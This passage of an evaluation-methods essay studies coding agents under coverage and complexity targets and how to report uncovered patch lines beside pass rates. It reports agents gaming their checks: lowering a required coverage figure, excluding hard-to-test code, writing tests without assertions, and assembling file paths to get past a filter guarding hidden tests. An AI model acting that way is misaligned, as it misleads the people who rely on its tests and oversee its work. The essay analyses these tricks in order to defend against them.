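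The advice already told agents to test error paths and edge cases and to assert on results. It also told them not to weaken tests or delete required behaviour. Comparing the coverage arm with the reminder arm therefore shows what the list adds to sensible advice. (The comparison also includes the effect of a paragraph in the task prompt that explained the measure.)

GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash each worked in every arm, on three benchmarks of long Python tasks graded by hidden tests. In Commit0, the agent rebuilds each of 25 libraries from its specification. In SlopCodeBench, it builds each of 35 programs in three to eight stages, and at each new stage it keeps its files but loses the earlier conversation. In SWE-EVO, it updates a published project to the next release. The coverage comparison for SWE-EVO used 29 of 35 updates, because in the other six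 the project's tests crashed before any of them ran.

### What the coverage list changed

To see whether agents acted on the list, Chapados and colleagues looked at functions that an agent had edited while some of their lines were uncovered, and checked how often coverage later rose. They also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity, $c_f$, is its number of branches plus one. If $n_f$ is its number of lines, not counting blank lines and comments, erosion is

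$$E_{10} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,c_f > 10} c_f\sqrt{n_f}}{\sum_{f} c_f\sqrt{n_f}}$$

The last two columns of the table give the difference between the coverage arm and the reminder arm in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark and model | Coverage later rose, reminder | Coverage later rose, coverage list | Hidden tests passed | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | 64% | 57% | +0.6 [−5.2, +6.3] | +0.7 [−0.9, +2.4] |
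| Commit0, GLM | 40% | 42% | +1.0 [−7.1, +9.0] | +1.5 [−2.0, +4.9] |
| Commit0, Haiku | 47% | 51% | −1.5 [−7.0, +3.9] | +2.1 [+0.2, +4.0] |
| Commit0, Luna | 59% | 86% | −1.6 [−7.8, +4.6] | 0.0 [−3.8, +3.8] |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | 17% | 95% | −0.1 [−2.7, +2.5] | +6.7 [+3.0, +10.4] |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | 10% | 38% | +2.1 [−3.8, +8.0] | +5.6 [+2.7, +8.5] |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | 49% | 85% | +0.4 [−7.1, +7.9] | +1.4 [−0.8, +3.6] |
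| SlopCodeBench, Luna | 26% | 84% | −0.2 [−3.3, +2.9] | +10.8 [+8.4, +13.3] |

On SlopCodeBench, all four models clearly acted on the list of uncovered lines, but on Commit0 only Luna did. Agents rebuilding a library probably write tests for much of it eventually, so an early message that a file has no tests may give them little new information.

These percentages have no confidence intervals and include any rise in coverage, however small. A function's coverage can also rise because the agent deleted the uncovered lines. The paper doesn't score what the new tests asserted.

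The list of uncovered lines had no detectable effect on correctness for any model on any benchmark. On SlopCodeBench, the estimate pooled over the four models is +0.1 points, with an interval from −1.6 to +1.9, so any average benefit was probably small. The SWE-EVO estimates are much less precise, with Luna's interval running from −20.0 to +28.9. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that an agent that misreads a specification will write tests that repeat the misreading, and those tests can run every line and pass.

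Adding the coverage list to the reminder raised erosion on SlopCodeBench for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. The reminder alone had lowered it by 20.2, 18.0 and 13.3 points respectively, so the list undid about a third of the improvement for DeepSeek and GLM and four fifths of it for Luna. I suspect the agents focused on the numerical target and neglected the advice to simplify their code. The arm with both lists offers some support for this, since on Commit0 DeepSeek brought 46% of overly complex functions under the limit when it saw only the complexity list, but 23% when it saw both.

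Measuring coverage after every turn can also be slow. In the DeepSeek and GLM runs, rerunning the tests added less than 1% to the model's working time on Commit0, but 33% to 44% on SlopCodeBench.

### What the complexity list changed

The paper's main positive result is about complexity, not coverage. With the complexity list, erosion on SlopCodeBench stayed at or below 2.2% at every stage for every model. In the reminder arm, it ended between 4.6% and 69.6%.

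Much of that drop came from splitting functions. Suppose a program has one 36-line function with a complexity of 12 and four 9-line functions with a complexity of 4. Its erosion is 72/120, or 60%. Splitting the long function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, lowers erosion to zero and leaves every branch in place. To correct for this, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if each function with a single caller were part of that caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained. The splitting wasn't necessarily bad, though. In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions, 17 came from dividing the code into named, testable pieces.

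Coverage by the hidden tests also appears only in the complexity results. On SlopCodeBench, this coverage improved for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, though for Luna only when the complexity list was shown on its own. On Commit0, the complexity list had no detectable effect on this coverage.

Coverage by hidden tests, the figure missing for the coverage list, would have helped to show whether agents reached their target by testing their code or by altering it. An agent can raise this coverage only by changing its code, for instance by dropping a feature that the hidden tests never call, and not by writing tests of its own.

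Some evidence also suggests that both lists together slightly reduced correctness on SlopCodeBench. In one analysis, they lowered the odds of passing a hidden test by 18% (interval 4% to 30%). The coverage list alone had no such effect, so the result can't be attributed to it.

### Ways to reach zero

Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, people find ways to improve the number without improving what it stands for. This could happen with coverage in the `minutes` patch, which has a wrong rule for days and a rule for weeks that nobody requested. Suppose the agent's own tests make the same calls as the graded tests, so both leave 4 of the 18 lines uncovered, and the agent then tries to reduce the number of uncovered lines to zero.

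| What the agent does | Uncovered by its own tests | Uncovered by the graded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests both rules against the right answers and corrects the rule for days | 0 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Calls `minutes("3d")` and `minutes("2w")` without checking the results | 0 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Adds exclusion comments to both rules | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Writes each rule on a single line | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
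| Deletes both rules | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Only the first response exposes the fault. The task didn't need the rule for weeks, so deleting it is an improvement. Deleting the rule for days breaks something the original function could do, but every graded test still passes.

### What agents have been seen to do

In *How I've been using Claude Code*, MacIver (2026) describes first-hand how an agent worked under a coverage target. Claude wrote the first draft of about 90% of MacIver's code for Hegel, a testing library that requires 100% coverage. Claude repeatedly lowered the required figure, usually to about 98% and once to 30%. When MacIver asked it to write the missing tests, they were too poor to merge. Once it could no longer lower the figure, it often tried to exclude code that was hard to test. This is one developer's experience with models from early 2026, but it documents exclusions,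 bad tests, and a method that isn't in the table, which is changing the coverage rule.

Weak tests are also common where no coverage target is known to have been involved. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified 86,156 test-file changes in agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. In 80.2% of them, the added lines had no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a result exists. That figure overstates the problem, because a changed file may already have had good assertions elsewhere. Among newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

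*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) gives a milder picture. It classed 14.63% of agents' assertions as weak, a higher share than for people, though the gap was smaller than expected. The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Banik and colleagues count a test file with no assertions as weak, but such a file has no effect on the percentage of assertions that are weak.

Agents may write some of these tests only to see what their program does. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that, for all five models, the tests agents wrote while resolving issues contained more print statements than assertions. An agent can notice a mistake by reading a printed value, but printing a wrong value doesn't make the test fail.

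Training on coverage can cause a related problem. *CVeDRL* (2026) describes a model that learned to write tests through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each attempt. When the reward rose in proportion to coverage, the model favoured ordinary inputs and overlooked many boundary conditions. The remedy was to make the last few lines worth more. For a coverage of $c$, the new reward is

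$$r(c) = \frac{e^{\alpha c} - 1}{e^{\alpha} - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 3$, chosen here for illustration, raising coverage from 80% to 90% adds about eight times as much reward as raising it from 10% to 20%. The model then wrote more tests for hard-to-reach logic. But this part of the reward depends only on which lines ran, so it is the same whether or not a test contains an assertion.

An agent could raise coverage by putting more code on each line or by deleting error handling, but there seems to be no published case of either so far. Error handling would be the obvious thing to delete because it is hard to trigger in a test.

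Agents don't always maximize a score. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent restructuring code to improve a maintainability score sometimes stopped short of a perfect 10 because it judged the remaining fault to be inherent in the algorithm.

### Defences for a benchmark

A benchmark can compute coverage from hidden tests that the agent can't edit. In the `minutes` example, the figure would then stay at 4 of 18 even if the agent added calls with no assertions. The benchmark also shouldn't show agents this coverage while they work, because an agent that sees which lines the hidden tests skip would know where mistakes carry no penalty.

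To keep the tests hidden on Commit0, Chapados and colleagues at first relied on a filter that looked for certain words in file paths, but agents routinely got around it by assembling the paths from pieces. They excluded 36 runs in which agents accessed hidden material or finished library code. On the other two benchmarks, they isolated the agent through the operating system, which blocked every attempt to reach this material.

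The grader should also ignore exclusion comments, which takes one setting. Defining `exclude_lines` replaces Coverage.py's default exclusions, so a settings file in Google's Chromium project has to add the standard exclusion comment back by hand. A grader can leave that comment out, as long as it uses its own settings file and not the one in the agent's repository.

A working project may have good reasons to exclude some lines, so it can limit the number instead. The coverage script in hegeltest, the Rust version of Hegel, counts the excluded lines and doesn't let the count rise. It also removes the exclusion comment from any single line that turns out to be covered. For Python, *Finding unneeded pragmas* (Batchelder, 2025) presents a prototype that finds excluded lines that did run. The hegeltest script still exempts lines that only mark code as unreachable, so an agent could in theory replace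 a hard-to-test branch with one of these markers. MacIver hasn't found a better safeguard than human review.

Hidden tests don't help against denser lines or deleted code, as the last two rows of the table show. As with any SWE-bench-style task, the remedies are to reformat the code to one statement per line and to list the deleted lines that no graded test ran.

Coverage by hidden tests also doesn't measure the quality of the agent's own tests. The agent that found and fixed the fault scores the same 4 of 18 as the one that checked nothing, so the agent's own tests need a separate score.

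The easiest check is to search the tests for suspicious patterns. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, lists such patterns. They include tests with no assertions, assertions that are always true, error handlers that hide failures, and tests that write the file they then compare with the program's output.

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, used a stricter check. They replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful, then reran the tests:

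$$\text{vacuous-test rate} = \frac{\text{tests that still pass on the stubs}}{\text{tests that pass on the real code}}$$

Tests that call `minutes` without assertions would fail this check, because they pass no matter what the function returns. Pasternak and colleagues also planted small artificial faults in 240 projects and counted how many each set of tests detected. On average, the tests from all three agents detected more faults than the projects' human-written tests, so scoring fault detection separately can favour an agent. Claude Code wrote over seven times as many tests as the human developers, but it also had the highest average vacuous-test rate.

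Neither check catches a test with the wrong expected answer. If an agent asserts that `minutes("3d")` equals 72, the test fails on a stub and may detect many artificial faults, but it passes only while the bug remains. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 Codex runs and found that in 11.1% the agent had kept bad assertions, including some that preserved behaviour it had recognised as wrong. Running the agent's tests on the developer patch would expose the error if the developer kept the old rule for days. A test of something that exists only in the agent's patch would fail there too, so someone has to read the failures before counting them against the agent.

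## Reporting uncovered changes beside the pass rate

An evaluator who has measured coverage with hidden tests still has to report it in a way that lets readers compare agents. Current leaderboards offer few examples of how to do this. In November 2026, each entry on the SWE-bench site gave the percentage of tasks the agent resolved. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a pass rate and a weighted score for that version of the benchmark, which is now at version 2.0. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists the mean, best and worst scores over five attempts, along with cost and running time. For CursorBench, Epoch AI records correctness, cost, tokens and steps. None of these figures measures how much of an agent's patch the tests ran.

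Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* uses "coverage" to mean how many of its metrics are available for a result. The leaderboard for SWT-Bench, a benchmark that the company LogicStar helped develop, comes closest to reporting patch coverage, but its coverage figure measures generated tests, not agents' patches. One of the system cards that AI companies publish with new models could contain a coverage figure that no leaderboard shows.

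Dipongkor and colleagues want future benchmarks to focus on diff coverage. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* recommends publishing the share of code that is needed alongside the resolve rate, with developers' patches as a baseline. A similar approach would work for uncovered lines.

### Three figures for resolved tasks

Let $n_i$ be the number of executable lines an agent added in task $i$, and $u_i$ the number of those that no graded test ran. The report should give three figures for each agent:

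- the pooled uncovered share, $\sum u_i / \sum n_i$
- the share of patches with at least one uncovered line
- the median number of uncovered lines per patch

All three should cover resolved tasks only, because tests that fail partway understate coverage. Including failures would also mix the pass rate into the coverage figure. Results in *Echo* (2026), which describes a system that writes tests for SWT-Bench, show how strong this effect can be:

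| Average change coverage | First set of results | Second set of results |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that reproduced the issue | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Other tests | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| All tests | 58.5% | 53.8% |

Coverage within each group is nearly the same in both sets. The 4.7-point gap in the last row therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in the system's success rate, which was about 67% in the first set and 58% in the second.

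Reporting the same three figures for the developers' patches, under the same tests, gives readers a baseline. In Goel and colleagues' data on SWE-Bench Pro, only 60.9% of the average patch by GPT-5.6 Luna was needed to pass the tests, but that is still more than the 49.9% for the average developer patch.

The baseline also has to come from the tasks the agent resolved. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-6 Sol's average necessity was 2.2 points above the average for all developer patches. On matched tasks, the lead was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant.

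### Two agents with the same pass rate

In a constructed example, agents A and B both resolve all five tasks in a small benchmark. In task 4, A adds a 40-line fallback that no test triggers. B tends to add short error handlers, which the tests don't trigger either. Task 5 only requires removing a faulty line, and neither agent adds any code.

| Task | Agent A, uncovered lines | Share | Agent B, uncovered lines | Share | Developer, uncovered lines |
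|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 40 of 80 | 50% | 5 of 50 | 10% | 2 of 40 |
| 5 | no executable lines | – | no executable lines | – | no executable lines |
| Pooled | 40 of 99 | 40.4% | 10 of 69 | 14.5% | 2 of 59 |
| Average of the shares | | 12.5% | | 23.8% | |

B looks better on the pooled share and A on the average. Writing $s_i = u_i/n_i$ for the share in task $i$, the difference between the two summaries is

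$$\frac{\sum u_i}{\sum n_i} - \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(n_i, s_i)}{\bar{n}}$$

where the bars are averages over tasks and the covariance also divides by the number of tasks. The pooled share is higher when an agent's larger patches are the less tested ones, as with A, and lower when they are the better tested ones, as with B.

The pooled share is the chance that a line picked at random from all the code the agent added was never run by a test, which matters to someone taking on that code. The average is the expected share for a randomly chosen task, but it gives one missed line out of two the same weight as 40 out of 80. It can also vary widely when patches are small, so the scheme uses simpler per-patch figures.

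Those figures favour A. Only one of its four measurable patches has an uncovered line, compared with all four of B's, and the median number of uncovered lines is 0 for A and 2 for B. A reviewer would less often find something to check in A's work, but would find much more in task 4. A median of zero does not reflect the fallback at all, so it shouldn't appear without the pooled share.

Line-level and pull-request-level rates can also differ in real data. In Dipongkor and colleagues' Java sample, existing tests missed 38.5% of all changed lines, but 65.7% of pull requests had at least one missed line.

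Task 5, a pure deletion, has no uncovered share. The report should still count it towards the pass rate, but leave it out of the coverage figures and state how many such patches there were. Kusama and colleagues also exclude these cases from their coverage analysis. Leaving task 5 out doesn't affect the pooled share, because the patch adds nothing to either sum, but it does affect the average. Scoring task 5 as 0% uncovered would lower A's average to 10%, and scoring it as 100% would raise it to 30%.

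A published table for this benchmark could look like this, with invented numbers for the changes that the first table left out:

| Graded tests only; Coverage.py, line coverage, exclusion comments ignored | Agent A | Agent B | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Patches with executable added lines | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pooled uncovered share | 40.4% (40 of 99) | 14.5% (10 of 69) | 3.4% (2 of 59) |
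| Patches with an uncovered line | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Median uncovered lines per patch | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deleted executable lines that no test ran | 3 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Comment, documentation and configuration lines | 46 | 12 | 9 |
| Lines in test files | 130 | 85 | 40 |
| Executable lines added, relative to developers | 1.68 | 1.17 | 1 |

Deletions have their own row because they need a different check. Counting non-executable lines in the main figure's denominator would distort it, since an agent could lower its uncovered share by writing longer comments. These lines can also be numerous. In Goel and colleagues' study, tests made up 61% of agents' extra edits on SWE-bench Verified and documentation made up 13%.

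The heading names the coverage tool because tools count differently, especially across languages. For SWE-Bench Pro, Yu and colleagues had to combine line records from Coverage.py, line ranges from Go's profiler, and byte positions from the JavaScript engine V8. A benchmark with several languages should therefore give a separate figure for each language.

### Why the table includes patch size

An agent can lower its uncovered share by adding code that the tests happen to run. Suppose A also rewrites 300 lines of old, well-tested code. Its pooled share falls from 40.4% to 10.0% (40 of 399), although the fallback is as untested as before. The last row of the table would show the change, with added code rising from 1.68 to 6.76 times the developers' amount.

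Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compare sizes task by task. They count the files, the lines and the functions or methods that each patch changes, and compute

$$\rho = \log_{10}\frac{\text{count in the agent's patch}}{\text{count in the developer's patch}}$$

Taking the logarithm of the size ratio gives equal weight to patches that are larger or smaller than the developer's by the same factor. A patch twice as large as the developer's scores +0.30 and one half as large scores −0.30, so the two average to zero. The plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, average to 1.25.

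Their data cover six combinations of model and agent software on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. In the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved, its patches tended to be larger than the developers' on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, while the median was close to equal on the other three. Comments and documentation make up 33.8% of the lines in FeatureBench's reference patches, and an agent can pass without restoring them. This is a good reason to compare executable lines, but it doesn't explain why the agent also changed fewer files and functions.

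Shayanfar and colleagues treat the developer's patch as a point of comparison, not as the correct size. The ratio shows whether a low uncovered share came from a compact patch or from a lot of extra code that the tests ran.

### Agents that resolve different tasks

Two agents with the same pass rate seldom resolve the same tasks, and the difference can reverse a comparison. Suppose B had failed task 4. Its pooled share over the tasks it resolved would be 26.3% (5 of 19), which looks better than A's 40.4%. But on the tasks both resolved, A's share is 0% and B's is 26.3%. A's overall share is higher because A also resolved the task with the largest patch.

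Shayanfar and colleagues had the same problem with patch size. The share of resolved runs that changed about as many files as the developer did rose from 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6. They warn that this doesn't show that a larger model writes a smaller patch for a given task, because each model resolved a different set of tasks.

The remedy is to rank two agents only on tasks that both resolved, and to publish the number of those tasks. With many agents the common set shrinks quickly. The 18 models in Goel and colleagues' study resolved 482 different tasks between them, but the analysis contains only 114 that all 18 share. An alternative is to fit a model with a separate term for each task:

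$$s_{at} = \alpha_a + \beta_t + \varepsilon_{at}$$

Here $s_{at}$ is agent $a$'s uncovered share in task $t$, $\alpha_a$ is the agent's own level, $\beta_t$ is how hard the task is to cover, and $\varepsilon_{at}$ is the residual. We can then compare two agents through tasks that each shares with other agents. When Goel and colleagues made this adjustment to their necessity scores, the ranking of models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.99). The adjustment could change a ranking by uncovered share more, so it is worth checking.

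The tasks that every agent resolved are also likely to be easier, with smaller patches. The table should therefore keep each agent's figures for all the tasks it resolved, since they describe the code a user would get.

### Intervals from resampling tasks

A margin of error for the uncovered share has to allow for the fact that lines in the same patch are not independent. A's 40 uncovered lines all come from one decision to add a fallback. If an evaluator treated its 99 lines as independent, the standard error would be

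$$\sqrt{\frac{0.404 \times 0.596}{99}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 50%.

Resampling whole tasks, a form of the bootstrap, better reflects the uncertainty. The evaluator randomly draws four tasks from A's four measurable tasks, allowing repeats, computes the pooled share, and does this thousands of times. The fallback task is missing from 32% of the draws, and in those the share is zero. The middle 95% of the results runs from 0% to 49%. Four tasks are too few for a reliable interval of any kind, which is not apparent from the first calculation.

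This mistake is common in AI evaluation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

To compare two agents, the evaluator should draw the same tasks for both each time:

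```
tasks = tasks that both agents resolved,
        where both patches add executable lines
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw len(tasks) tasks from tasks, allowing repeats
    record pooled share of A - pooled share of B on this draw
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the recorded differences
```

Pairing usually narrows the interval because some tasks are hard to cover whoever writes the patch. For a simple average over tasks, Miller gives the formula

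$$SE_{A-B}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the agents' scores. If the two standard errors are equal and $r$ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but that looks like an arithmetic slip.) Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages and reserves it for more complicated estimates. The pooled share is one of those, because both its numerator and its denominator change with the tasks drawn.

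If an agent attempts each task several times, resampling should keep all its attempts at a task together. Tasks from the same project may also resemble each other because they share a test suite. SWE-bench has only 12 projects, too few to resample reliably, so its confidence intervals are probably still somewhat too narrow.

A leaderboard of 18 agents has 153 pairs, and some will differ by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that resamples whole groups and corrects for multiple comparisons. When the library was applied to nine models' published scores on a test of 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. SWE-bench Verified is much smaller, with 500 tasks.

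### Should coverage be part of one score?

The best argument for a single score is that readers ignore a second column. FrontierCode has both a pass rate and a score, but the chart in Epoch AI's database shows only the score. Also, if coverage didn't affect rankings, an agent that passed by luck with hundreds of lines the tests never ran would keep its rank. Lu and colleagues accept this reasoning for scope, so in FrontierCode a patch that breaks a scope limit can score zero even if it works.

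Benchmarks for test generation also combine coverage with success. TDD-Bench multiplies the two, and *DPIAgent* (2026) counts coverage only when the generated tests reproduce the issue, so a system can't score well by running the right lines without exposing the bug. These systems write the tests, so low coverage is a fault in their own work. Because a coding agent doesn't write the tests used to grade it, a combined score would penalise it for adding a necessary branch that someone else's tests don't run, and would reward it for deleting error handling.

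Multiplying the pass rate by the share of lines covered also hides differences between agents. An agent that resolves 80% of tasks with 10% of its lines uncovered would score 72, the same as one that resolves 72% with none uncovered. Most users would want to know which one they were getting. Once coverage affects an agent's rank, developers also have a reason to train for it, which creates a risk of gaming.

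Separate figures are better for a public comparison. If a leaderboard must have one number, the share of tasks resolved without any uncovered added line is at least easy to understand, but it ignores how many lines are uncovered. In the example, A would score 4 out of 5 and B 1 out of 5, despite A's 40 untested lines, and a one-line error handler would count as much as the whole fallback. A company choosing an agent for its own code can still set a coverage threshold, because it knows how good its tests are and can make exceptions.

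### How to word a result

The safest description of an uncovered line is "not exercised by these tests". Coverage can't show that a line is wrong or out of scope. Neither label would have fitted all four uncovered lines in the `minutes` patch, where one rule was needed but faulty and the other was correct but unrequested. "Untested" is also too strong when coverage was measured only on the graded tests, because other tests in the full suite may run the line.

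| Finding | Wording the data support | Wording they don't support |
|---|---|---|
| B's pooled uncovered share is 14.5% | "The graded tests did not exercise 14.5% of the executable lines B added in resolved tasks" | "14.5% of B's code is wrong" or "out of scope" |
| The other 85.5% ran | "The graded tests ran 85.5% of these lines" | "The tests verified 85.5% of B's code" |
| A patch only deletes lines | "No executable lines added" | "Fully covered" |
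| One agent has a lower share on common tasks | "The tests exercised more of its added code on the tasks both agents resolved", with the number of tasks and the interval | "It writes safer code" |
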